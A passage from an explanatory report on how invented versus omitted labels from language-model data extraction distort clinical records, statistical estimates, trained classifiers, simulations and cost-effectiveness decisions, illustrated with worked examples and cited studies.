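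This works only because the pharmacist reads the report before anyone counts it as a case. If the label went straight into a table of confirmed cases, a wrong entry would do far more than 1 unit of harm. A separate "possible case" field keeps reports that need review separate from confirmed cases. It would be useful for facts such as a concern about a paracetamol overdose or a report of a suspicious injury, both of which GPT-4 omitted in the emergency-department study.

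Some databases store a yes-or-no field as "no" until somebody changes it, and some spreadsheets treat an empty cell as zero in a calculation. An omitted allergy is then recorded as no allergy. A model can make the same mistake by itself. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as "nil known". The researchers counted this as incorrect content, not as an omission, because the field was not empty.

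Software that turns every blank into "no" undermines the decision rule as well as the data. The rule depends on a blank being harmless when the source gives no value. After the conversion, even a correct blank becomes an unsupported label, because the source doesn't record that the patient had no allergies. The remedy is to store "unknown" as a separate value and check that every later step preserves it.

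Doctors often fail to refer people with epilepsy who could benefit from surgery, and a model can screen patient records for these candidates. A false alarm takes up a specialist's time to read one chart, while an omission may leave a patient with seizures that surgery could have stopped.

*Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026) reviews two projects of this kind. One combined several models' votes on the records of 110 patients and identified all 29 whom experts judged eligible for surgery, including 13 for whom nobody had previously considered it. It wrongly flagged about 4% of the others, or roughly three people. Three unnecessary chart reviews are little extra work for 13 new candidates, although the study was retrospective and came from a single centre.

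The other project screened 310 patients over 12 months, and staff reviewed the 15 whom the model ranked highest. Eight met the criteria for a surgical evaluation. Each of the seven false alarms took staff one chart review. Nobody reviewed the other 295 charts by hand, so the number of eligible patients the model missed is unknown.

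## How does each error distort a statistical estimate?

An error in a clinical note can harm the patient it describes. A statistical estimate combines many records, so the distortion depends mostly on whether the errors cancel out.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 1,000 patients with an infection had a severe case. In fact, 200 (20%) had severe cases and 800 had mild ones. The notes don't give the severity for a random 200 of the 1,000 patients. A model extracts it correctly for the remaining 800, of whom 160 (20%) had severe cases.

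If the model leaves the 200 fields empty, an analyst divides 160 by 800 and still gets 20%. The estimate only becomes a little less precise. Its standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another, is

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of patients)

This rises from about 1.26 percentage points with 1,000 patients to 1.41 with 800.

If the model enters "severe" in all 200 fields, the estimate becomes 360 ÷ 1,000, or 36%. If it enters "mild" in all of them, the estimate is 16%.

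Omitted labels can cause bias too. Suppose the notes give the severity for all 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have severe cases, but the model omits the label for half of the severe cases and none of the mild ones. The table then has 100 severe cases among 900 labeled patients, or 11.1% instead of 20%.

| What the table contains | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
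| All 1,000 labels, correct | 20.0% | 1.26 | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| 200 random blanks | 20.0% | 1.41 | 17.2% to 22.8% |
| The 200 filled with "severe" | 36.0% | 1.52 | 33.0% to 39.0% |
| The 200 filled with "mild" | 16.0% | 1.16 | 13.7% to 18.3% |
| Half of the severe cases omitted | 11.1% | 1.05 | 9.1% to 13.2% |

The last three intervals exclude the true share. Two of them are narrower than the interval from an error-free table, so those two wrong estimates look more precise than the correct one.

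### Why are the fields blank?

Statisticians sort missing data by what determines the chance of a blank:

- Data are missing completely at random if every patient has the same chance of a blank.
- Data are missing at random, despite the name, if the chance depends only on other information in the table, such as the ward.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among patients who otherwise look alike.

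An analyst can often correct for blanks that depend on other columns. Suppose 500 of the patients were inpatients, 30% of them severe, and 500 were outpatients, 10% of them severe. The model omits the severity of 200 random inpatients, perhaps because their notes are longer. The table then has 140 severe cases among 800 patients, or 17.5%. But the analyst can calculate the share in each group and weight the groups by their true sizes, which gives the true share of 20%.

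The same weighting method barely helps when the model omits half of the severe cases in both groups. It raises the estimate only from 11.1% to 11.5%, because the patients with blanks differ from the others in severity, which the table doesn't record for them.

An analyst cannot tell from the table alone which kind of missing data it has, but can count the blanks and calculate the most they could change the estimate. If all 100 omitted patients had mild cases, the true share would be 10%, and if all had severe cases, it would be 20%. This range is wide, but it includes the true share whatever the reason for the blanks, provided that the filled fields are correct.

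For the 200 patients whose notes give no severity, the same calculation gives a range of 16% to 36%. The two ends of this range are the estimates the analyst got when the model filled every blank with "mild" or with "severe". The analyst can report the whole range if the model leaves the blanks in place, but otherwise gets only one end of it, which looks like the answer.

### What an invented label removes

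All the standard methods for missing data require the analyst to know which entries are missing. The analyst can drop the incomplete records or give more weight to similar complete ones. Another method, multiple imputation, fills each blank with several plausible values, repeats the analysis for each completed table and widens the confidence interval to reflect how much the results differ.

An invented label fills a blank with a single plausible value and doesn't mark it as a guess. Even if the model happened to enter the right mix of 40 "severe" and 160 "mild" labels, the analyst would calculate a standard error of 1.26 points, as if the notes had given the severity of all 1,000 patients.

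Guessing can still give a more accurate estimate than leaving fields blank. Suppose staff wrote the shortest notes about the sickest patients, so the notes give no severity for half of the severe cases. If a model correctly leaves those 100 fields blank, the estimated share of severe cases is 11.1%. If it enters "severe" for 75 of them and "mild" for 25, the estimate is 17.5%, much closer to the true 20%, even though the notes support none of the 100 labels.

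Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, accepted some guesses for a similar reason. They used GPT-5 to extract the stage of lymphedema, a chronic swelling of the limbs, from hospital notes. Only 13 of 100 notes checked gave a stage explicitly. GPT-5 could answer that it was unsure, but it sometimes inferred a stage from the description of the patient's condition. In a sample of the final step, it added a stage 11 times and was wrong three times. Many of the added stages may be fair inferences from examination findings, and Fisher and colleagues judged them worth the added noise.

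### The misclassification matrix

A misclassification matrix gives the chance of each recorded label for each true one. With a column for blanks, it can describe both errors:

| Case | True severity | Recorded as severe | Recorded as mild | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random blanks | severe | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| | mild | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| The 200 filled with "severe" | severe | 100% | 0% | 0% |
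| | mild | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Half of the severe cases omitted | severe | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| | mild | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Random blanks cause no bias because severe and mild cases are equally likely to be blank. When there are no blanks, two numbers describe the whole matrix: the sensitivity r, which is the chance that the model labels a severe case "severe", and the false positive rate f, which is the chance that it labels a mild case "severe". The share in the table is then

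recorded share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

With r = 100% and f = 20%, a true share of 20% becomes 36%. An analyst who knows r and f can reverse the calculation, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (recorded share − f) ÷ (r − f)

This gives (36% − 20%) ÷ 80%, or 20%. The calculation fails if r equals f, because severe and mild cases would then be equally likely to be labeled "severe", and the label would provide no information about severity.

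For rare categories, false positives distort the estimated share far more than missed cases do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Suppose the true share is 0.1%. If the model misses a tenth of the violations, the estimate is a tenth too low. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, the estimate is about 90% too high, because nearly all content is acceptable. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust their prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

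When the two error rates are equal, missed cases distort the estimate more than false positives only if the category is common. If the true share is 80% and both error rates are 5%, false positives add 1 percentage point to the estimate and missed cases remove 4.

The harm from each error also depends on how the data is used. In the earlier search for 20 cases of liver failure among 10,000 reports, false flags did little harm because a pharmacist read each one. If nobody checked the flags and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the other reports, the recorded share of liver failure cases would be 1.2% instead of 0.2%. Missing five of the 20 cases, with no false flags, would lower the share only from 0.2% to 0.15%.

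Over-specific labels distort estimates only at their own level of detail. If a model enters "child under 5" when the source says only that an outbreak was among "children", it inflates the count for under-fives, but an analyst who merges the age bands still gets the right count for children.

### Comparisons between groups

When researchers compare groups, the estimate also depends on whether the errors differ between them. Suppose the 200 patients whose notes give no severity are a random 100 of the inpatients and a random 100 of the outpatients.

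| What the model does with the 200 fields | Inpatients severe | Outpatients severe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them blank | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Enters "severe" for a random 20% in each group | 28% | 12% | 16 points |
| Enters "severe" for inpatients and "mild" for outpatients | 44% | 8% | 36 points |

Random guesses that ignore the group make the two groups look more alike. Guesses based on what is typical of each group exaggerate the difference, here to almost twice its true size. Yet overall accuracy is similar, at about 94% for the random guesses and 92% for those based on group patterns.

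In *Large Language Models* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan give the general rule for a regression in which the model's label is the outcome:

estimated effect = true effect + effect of the group on the model's errors

In the last row of the table, the labels overstate severity by 14 points for inpatients and understate it by 2 points for outpatients. Together, these errors add 16 points to the difference between the groups, raising it from 20 to 36. A high accuracy score doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show how the errors differ between groups.

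Ludwig and colleagues also had five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. They then related the labels to the company's later stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction.

### How often do wrong labels change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the result from human labels with the results from the models' labels.

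| Source of labels | Found a difference where human labels showed none | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest.

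Random labels hid nearly every real difference but rarely created a false one. The language models created false differences about three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that their errors varied between the groups. When GPT-4o correctly found a difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the human result only 2.7% of the time. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 93% led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

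These figures call for some caution because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and because errors were most common for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where a different sample of human labels might also have changed the conclusion. Baumann and colleagues also didn't compare wrong labels with blanks, so their results don't show whether blanks would have done less damage.

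### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers can estimate the models' errors by having people label a random sample of the records. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, give the formula for a mean, adapted from a method called prediction-powered inference. With "severe" counted as 1 and "mild" as 0, it is

corrected share = model's share in all records − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

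Suppose the model has filled the 200 fields with "severe", giving an estimate of 36%. The hospital determines the true severity for another 100 patients from the same population. The model labels 36 of them severe, but only 20 are. The average gap is 0.16, or 16 percentage points, so the corrected share is 36% − 16% = 20%.

In practice the sample won't match the population so neatly. The standard error of the corrected share is

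√(variance of the model's labels ÷ N + variance of the gaps ÷ n)

where N is the number of records with only a model's label and n is the number in the human-labelled sample. Here it is 3.97 points. The 100 human labels alone would give 4.00 points, so the 1,000 model labels add almost nothing. If the model wrongly labelled only 2% of patients as severe, the standard error would fall to 1.9 points. Correction removes the bias in both cases, but it gives a precise estimate only when the model makes few errors.

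To correct a regression, Ludwig and colleagues use the human-labelled sample to estimate the group's effect on the model's errors, then subtract that estimate from the original result. They tested this on bills in the US Congress, whose topics trained annotators had labelled. In each of 1,000 simulations, they took 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were substantially biased in most combinations of topic, model and prompt they tried. The corrected estimates were reliably close to the truth and always more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

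Baumann and colleagues found less benefit. With correction methods, false differences fell greatly, but the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that combined human and model labels. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement with Ludwig and colleagues, who tested the correction only on the topics of bills. Baumann and colleagues used 37 tasks, including several on which the models did badly, and model labels improve precision only if their errors vary little enough.

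Software exists for these corrections, such as the R package *dsl*, listed in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), researchers may also get more precise results by keeping the model's probability for every label instead of keeping only the most likely label.

### What human labels cannot repair

In the hospital example, if the notes don't give the severity, a reviewer can only replace an invented label with a blank. The correction formula needs the true value, so somebody would have to get it from another source, such as the treating doctor.

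The sample also has to be random. Dobi and colleagues warn that a convenience sample can give misleading error rates if the model makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that researchers who treat fallible human labels as the truth measure how often the model agrees with the annotators, not how often it is right. They can adjust for this if they know the annotators' error rates, but the method assumes that, within each kind of case, people and models make mistakes independently of each other.

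No correction helps if the categories are wrong for the question. Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks, the written instructions that define each category, and found that their definitions of a protest differed. One excludes events where the protesters are violent, and another includes them.

They then simulated a study estimating the effect of peaceful protests on some outcome. In the simulated data, peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent events had a strong negative one. Each of the 250 simulations used 10,000 model labels and 1,000 human labels, and applied a standard correction. When the codebook excluded violence, the corrected estimates were unbiased, and more accurate models made them more precise. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the corrected estimates were biased however accurate the model was.

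The formula for a mean shows why. If the codebook leads both the model and the annotator to label a riot as a protest, the gap between their labels is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. The same would happen at the hospital if the schema never defined "severe" and everyone counted any overnight stay as severe. Halterman and Keith's simulation used artificial data with two opposite effects, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

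### When the labels train another model

Some projects use extracted labels to train a smaller model, which then learns the errors in those labels. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained classifiers on labels from two small Qwen models. Classifiers that sorted products into categories were 96% accurate when trained on human labels, 93% with labels from the larger Qwen model, and 66% with labels from the smaller one. On political manifestos and offensive tweets, both the Qwen models and the classifiers did worst on rare categories. More training data did not solve the problem because the additional labels contained the same systematic errors.

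Omitted labels can do at least as much damage in training. In *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber studied models that learn to extract facts, such as people's birth dates, from text. When a language model writes the training texts from a list of facts, it may add facts that aren't on the list. The researchers call these additions hallucinations, and call them relevant if they are the kind of fact the trained model should extract. For example, a text might give the birth dates of Alan Bean and Nikola Tesla when the labels include only Bean's. For the model trained on that text, Tesla's birth date is an omitted label.

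Deleting one label from every training example that had at least two, to imitate relevant hallucinations, removed 28% of all labels. The trained model's recall fell from 93.0% to 73.9%, while its precision fell only from 93.1% to 91.4%. Irrelevant hallucinations, such as adding that Bean was an astronaut when the schema covers only birth dates, had little effect, lowering recall to 91.0%.

In a test on longer documents, recall fell from 68.8% to 29.6% when the training labels were much less complete. That test compared two versions of a dataset that may have differed in other ways, so the test with deleted labels is better evidence that missing labels were the cause. Both drops probably happened because training treated every unlabelled fact as something the model should not extract, much as some databases turn an empty field into "no".

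## What happens when the labels feed a simulation or decision model?

An invented label can change the numbers in a simulation, as it does in a statistical estimate, but it can also add a kind of person, vehicle or machine that doesn't exist, because many simulations use the labels in a table to decide which kinds to include. In an agent-based model, for example, thousands of simulated individuals (agents) follow the rules for their class, so an invented class needs rules and numbers of its own.

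### An evacuation plan with an invented class

Suppose a county is planning to evacuate 2,000 residents who have no car. All of them could board an ordinary bus, and a bus holds 50 people, so the county needs 40 bus trips. A language model extracts each resident's transport needs from registration forms. The forms of 500 residents show that they are over 75 but don't mention their mobility, and the model enters "special vehicle" for all of them. This is what happens next:

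1. The simulation creates a class of agents for every distinct value in the transport column, so it adds a class for special vehicles.
2. The 500 members of this class come out of the bus class, which leaves 1,500 bus passengers and 30 bus trips.
3. The simulation cannot run until the new class has a vehicle capacity. The forms don't give one, so the planner accepts the software's default of four passengers.
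4. The plan shows 125 special trips (500 ÷ 4) as well as the 30 bus trips.

The default capacity of the special vehicles now determines how long the evacuation takes. Suppose the county has ten buses and five special vehicles, and every round trip takes an hour. The buses could have moved all 2,000 residents in four hours, but the special vehicles, at the default of four passengers each, need 25 hours to move their 500. With a default of eight, they would need 13 hours. More research into special vehicles could improve the capacity figure, but it would not show that these 500 residents don't need them.

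If the language model leaves the transport field empty for the 500 residents, the planner can run the decision model with different values for how many of them can take a bus, and see that the county needs between 30 and 40 bus trips. This is called sensitivity analysis. The planner can then book all 40 trips, wasting ten at most, and phone the 500 residents to find out whether any of them need a special vehicle.

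But some programs drop records with an empty field. In that case the county plans 30 trips and strands 500 people.

| Treatment of the 500 residents | Bus trips planned | Special trips planned | Residents left out of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly assigned to buses | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigned to an invented class | 30 | 125 | 0 |
| Field left empty and visible | 30 to 40 | not yet known | 0 |
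| Field left empty and records dropped | 30 | 0 | 500 |

The field is correctly left blank here, because the forms don't give the information. If the forms did give it and the model left it out, the numbers of trips would be the same. The best and worst ways of handling the missing information both start with an empty field, so how much harm a blank causes depends mostly on what the program does with it.

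### When does an error change the decision?

Decision-makers usually compare options. An error that adds the same amount to every option cancels out, as it does in a comparison between groups. *SIRIS* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell when simulation errors matter, cites earlier work showing that an error that differs between options can widen, narrow or reverse the gap between them.

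If the county is choosing between two bus companies, the invented class adds the same 125 special trips to both bids, so the cheaper company is still cheaper. The invented class matters more if the choice is between two kinds of bus. Suppose an ordinary bus costs £500 a trip, and anyone who can't board it needs a special vehicle at £400 a trip. A bus with a ramp costs £700 a trip and can carry everyone.

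| | Ordinary buses and special vehicles | Buses with ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs a special vehicle (the truth) | £20,000 | £28,000 |
| Invented class of 500 | £65,000 | £28,000 |

The invented class makes the first option look £45,000 more expensive than it is. The county therefore chooses the ramps, and the error costs it £8,000 more than it needed to spend. If the ramps had cost more than £65,000, the county would have chosen the first option anyway, and the error would have cost nothing.

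If the field is empty, the planner can calculate where the decision changes. Ordinary buses are cheaper if at most 84 of the 500 residents need a special vehicle. Phoning a random sample of residents would probably show whether more than 84 do.

### Where do the numbers for a class come from?

Guessing some inputs is normal in simulation. The developers of one published model of shop staff had only a small sample of measured task times, so they used triangular distributions, which need only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. They set some probabilities, such as those describing customers' patience, by informed guesswork. They documented these choices, so readers can question them. An invented class requires similar guesses about its inputs, but nobody knows that the class itself is also a guess.

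In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) used the paper on shop staff to test whether language models can document the data behind an agent-based model. Siebers had co-written the shop staff paper, and a person had already filled in a standard form of 39 questions about it. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Flash 3 answered the same questions and five new ones. Outright fabrications were rare, and the models presented them as inferences because the prompt told them to mark anything the paper did not state.

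The study's scores measure how similar two answers are, not whether they are correct. Out of a maximum of 1, similarity averaged 0.50 between the human and the models and 0.59 between models. When DeepSeek answered the form eight times, its answers were more consistent for descriptive questions, such as which data the authors used (0.75), than for questions about why they made a choice (0.55). In one case, the human gave the model's purpose as "prediction", while DeepSeek gave it as explanation and description. Siebers and Frantz judged DeepSeek to be right. The study covered only one paper, so it can't show how often such models invent data sources.

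A shared database could spread an invented value to many simulations. *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a global repository of figures on infectious diseases, which modellers would use during outbreaks. AI would help find and extract the figures. So far the researchers have tested only how well language models select relevant articles, which comes before extraction.

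### Extraction tests that stop before the simulation

Most research on extracting simulation inputs checks whether the inputs are right but doesn't run the simulation. *Enhancing Information Extraction for Simulation Modelling Using Large Language Models* (Brunschwiler, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, on descriptions of five systems, including a juice factory and a restaurant. For each system, the model had to list the parts of a simulation, such as sources (where items enter), process steps and sinks (where they leave). The researchers ran each prompt 50 times, with either no example or one worked example from another system. The table gives the average F1.

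| Part of the simulation | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables, such as staff numbers | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| Parameters, such as processing time | 0.297 | 0.898 |
| Process steps | 0.592 | 0.564 |
| Key metrics, such as waiting time | 0.605 | 0.322 |
| Sources | 0.202 | 0.284 |
| Sinks | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Overall | 0.462 | 0.528 |

The worked example tripled the score for parameters but almost halved it for key metrics. Even the low scores may be too high, because an answer counted as a match if its spelling was at least 50% similar to the reference.

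The model's inventions included a "distribution centre" that was not in the reference and a new category heading, "inbound activities". A program that expects six fixed headings could reject the new heading. The distribution centre would look like an ordinary part of the system, and the modeller would have to give it a capacity and a processing time. Brunschwiler and colleagues don't report how many such inventions there were.

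Some omissions would be obvious as soon as the simulation ran. If the language model omitted the source, for example, nothing would enter the factory. But if it omitted a process step such as washing, the simulation would still run, and the factory would look faster than it is.

Jia, Fu and Zhang (2026), in *BEMEval-Doc2Schema*, tested extraction for models that calculate a building's energy use. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 read documents about three homes and filled in one of two schemas. HPXML is detailed, with many levels of nested fields, while EPC is a simpler, flat list. The prompt told the models not to infer anything, and to leave out a field rather than fill in a default. The score is

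correct fields ÷ fields in the reference

| Home | Schema | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test house | HPXML | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Net-zero research house | HPXML | 0.005 | 0.166 |
| Factory-built apartment | EPC | 0.480 | 0.851 |

For the standard test house, a worked example raised the scores to 0.010 and 0.082. The schema seems to matter a great deal, but each home appears with only one schema, so some of the difference could come from the homes. The models also often wrote a program instead of extracting the data directly, which may explain some of the scores near zero.

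The score doesn't distinguish between a field the model left out and one it filled in wrongly, though these errors would affect an energy calculation differently. If the model leaves out the wall insulation, the software may stop or use a default, whereas if the model enters the wrong insulation, the software will calculate a heating bill from it. The score also gives every field the same weight, whether or not it affects energy use. Jia and colleagues plan to measure the effect on simulations in future work.

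### Does later processing remove the errors?

Data often go through another step before they reach a simulation, and this step can shrink or enlarge an error. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues studied one such step in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026). Public-health simulations often need an artificial population that matches the real one in each neighbourhood. Researchers usually build it from a survey by iterative proportional fitting, which repeatedly adjusts the weight of each survey record until the totals match the census.

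Anderson and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make up survey responses for adults in Colorado and Mississippi. These responses weren't extracted from documents, but the fitting step works the same way on records that are. The researchers compared each variable with the real survey before and after fitting, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Source and state | Variable | Difference before fitting | Difference after fitting |
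|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Mississippi | smoking | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4.1, Mississippi | income | 0.102 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4.1, Mississippi | health insurance | 0.178 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, Mississippi | body mass index | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Colorado | depression | 0.010 | 0.030 |

Across both models, both states and 14 variables, fitting reduced the error in 35 of 56 cases, increased it in 14 and left it unchanged in seven. Fitting adjusts the records to match the census only on age, sex, race, income and education. The values for body mass index and depression stay attached to each record, so a change that corrects the ages can increase the error in these variables.

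Fitting could not restore a missing category because it only changes the weights of existing records. GPT-4.1's records included no uninsured people, so the finished populations had none either. A simulation of who delays seeing a doctor because of the cost would lack the group most important to the question.

By the same logic, fitting doesn't remove an invented category. It can reduce the weight of the records in that category, but usually not to zero. The Colorado population had about 4.4 million adults built from 6,220 records, so each record represented about 700 people on average. A single invented label could give about 700 simulated people a characteristic that nobody reported.

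The effect on the finished populations depended on the variable. In Colorado, the estimated share of people with insurance in each neighbourhood correlated at 0.59 with official figures when the population came from the real survey. The correlation was 0.22 with Gemini's data and −0.08 with GPT-4.1's, so neither was much use for finding neighbourhoods with low coverage. For poor general health, the correlations were much closer, at 0.83 for the real survey and 0.74 and 0.77 for the two models.

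The researchers also dropped every record that contained a code outside the permitted list, to avoid introducing bias by correcting it. One such code therefore removed the other 13 answers in the record. If these codes are more common for one group of people, dropping the records makes that group a smaller share of the data.

### What happens when researchers run the model with errors in it?

No published experiment seems to have put equal numbers of invented and omitted labels into the same simulation. The closest experiments used other mixtures of errors.

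Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *SimAgents*, used GPT-4 to read papers about simulations of the universe and write the settings needed to repeat them. They checked the settings for 41 simulations and counted three types of error. The first was a setting name that isn't in the software's manual, such as "FinalRedshift", which is an out-of-schema label. The second was a real setting from the wrong kind of simulation, such as one that would switch on gas in a simulation that contained only dark matter. This is close to an invented class, since it adds a kind of matter the original did not have. The third was a wrong value. The table shows the average number of errors per simulation.

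| Set-up | Wrong value | Setting from the wrong kind of simulation | Setting name not in the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two copies with the same role | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Two copies with different roles | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In the last set-up, one copy read the paper and the other read the manual, which nearly eliminated settings from the wrong kind of simulation. The researchers considered made-up names less dangerous than wrong values, because made-up names are easier to detect and filter out, while wrong values often look plausible. In one case, the paper and the software used different units, so the simulated region was a thousandth of its proper width. The simulation still ran, but produced a drastically different pattern of matter. The researchers don't report a similar run with gas switched on by mistake.

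*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through to a decision. Engineers shake a satellite's folded solar panels before launch to check that they are sound. They reduce the vibration, or "notch" it, at frequencies where the panels would otherwise shake too violently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus filled in 76 fields from the Chinese test records, and a program used some of these to decide where to notch.

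Without any checks, 16 of 20 extractions led to exactly the right decisions and three differed only by rounding. In the last one, Qwen-plus copied accelerations in metres per second squared but labelled them as multiples of gravity (g), which made them 9.81 times too high. The program would still have run, and the range of frequencies that it notched unnecessarily would have been about 24% larger.

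Qwen-plus also invented a threshold for aborting a test, but the program did not use this field, so the error had no effect on the notching. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave the threshold as 65 g in all five versions of the records it read. The records give 65 g as the limit for the panels' response but state no abort threshold, and the measurement files show that the real ones were about 82 g and 130 g.

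Real errors were rare, so Wu and colleagues planted 19 errors, 16 of them in fields the program used. Without checks, one of the 16 stopped the program, two changed nothing and the other 13 had large effects.

| Planted error | Effect if nothing stopped it |
|---|---|
| Response limit of 56 g instead of 65 g | 16% more unnecessary notching |
| Response limit of 650 g instead of 65 g | no protection in some frequency ranges where the panels would exceed the limit |
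| All accelerations in the wrong unit | 663% more unnecessary notching |
| One of three directions of shaking omitted | predicted upper limits held for 58% of the relevant measurements instead of 100% |

Unnecessary notching makes the test too gentle, while too little notching could damage the panels.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a plausible wrong value matters more than a missing one because it is harder to notice. Their omitted direction is a counterexample because an entry missing from a list, like a dropped record, leaves no empty cell. When the researchers accepted any value that had a supporting quotation or a second model's agreement, two of the 16 errors got through. Both were omissions from lists, and they got through because every remaining entry was correct and had a supporting quotation. The planted errors did not include an invented category, so the experiment can't show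 how much harm one would do.

A simulation that runs is weak evidence that its inputs are right. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), language models extracted specifications for physics simulations, and the researchers corrected a growing share of the errors. Between 80 and 143 of 220 simulations ran before the corrections, depending on the language model and the set-up, and between 80 and 153 ran after the researchers corrected every error they could. The errors included missing, extra and different entries, but the researchers corrected all three kinds together, so the results don't show which kind did the most damage.

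### Do extraction errors change cost-effectiveness results?

Health services use decision models to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. The usual result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

ICER = extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra benefit of the new treatment

A review of language models in epilepsy care by Ge and colleagues states that extraction errors can alter economic estimates, but the study it cites, by Kamalmaz and colleagues (2026), found only a small change. In that study, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters extracted the results of epilepsy surgery from the hospital notes of 69 patients. Its extraction accuracy was 95.65%, and it correctly classified 91.2% of outcomes as good or bad. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio based on its labels differed by 2.08% from the ratio based on a database that researchers had kept as the patients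 were treated.

A made-up example shows how 9% of the labels can be wrong while the ICER changes by only 2%. Suppose 60 of 100 patients do well after surgery, compared with 10% of patients who take only medicine, and surgery costs £30,000 more per patient. The ICER is £30,000 ÷ (60% − 10%), or £60,000 for each additional good outcome.

| What happens to nine labels | Recorded share of good outcomes | ICER |
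|---|---|---|
| All are correct | 60 of 100 | £60,000 |
| Five good outcomes become bad and four bad ones become good | 59 of 100 | £61,200 |
| Nine good outcomes become bad | 51 of 100 | £73,200 |
| Nine good outcomes are left blank, and the analyst drops those patients | 51 of 91 | £65,200 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, 91%, but the ICER is 2% too high in the second and 22% too high in the third. If the health service pays up to £70,000 for each good outcome, it would reject surgery only with the third row's labels. Leaving the same nine outcomes blank distorts the ICER less than half as much as recording them as bad. The small error in the epilepsy study may therefore mean that the wrong labels mostly cancelled out. The study covered only 69 patients at one hospital, so it is weak evidence that wrong labels would cancel out elsewhere.

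A model can also miss rare events and still produce accurate totals. Ge and colleagues describe a simulated drug trial in which language models extracted results from notes about 240 made-up patients. The estimated effect of the drug differed from a human reviewer's by 1%, and the rates of symptoms by at most 3%. If the 3% refers to percentage points, a model could miss every case of a side effect that occurred in two of the 240 patients (0.8%) and still be within that margin.

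Ganna, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer more reassuring evidence in *Benchmarking Generative AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation*. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find five inputs for an existing model of depression treatment, including probabilities, costs and measures of quality of life. Two reviewers gave ChatGPT and Claude 10 out of 12 and Gemini 9. The three sets of inputs led to similar cost-effectiveness results.

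Similar results don't prove that the inputs were right, since the AI models could have relied on the same published studies or made the same mistake. The test also had little chance of detecting invented or omitted labels. The researchers had already chosen the decision model's five inputs, so an AI model could not add a category, and published estimates existed for those inputs.

Most of the lost points were for unclear citations and incomplete reporting of uncertainty, not for wrong values. Ganna and colleagues treat these as minor deficits, but omitting uncertainty can affect a decision. If an AI model reports a cost of £5,000 and omits the published range of £2,000 to £9,000, the analyst has to look up the range, guess one or treat the cost as certain.

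## What reduces invented labels, and how many true ones are lost?

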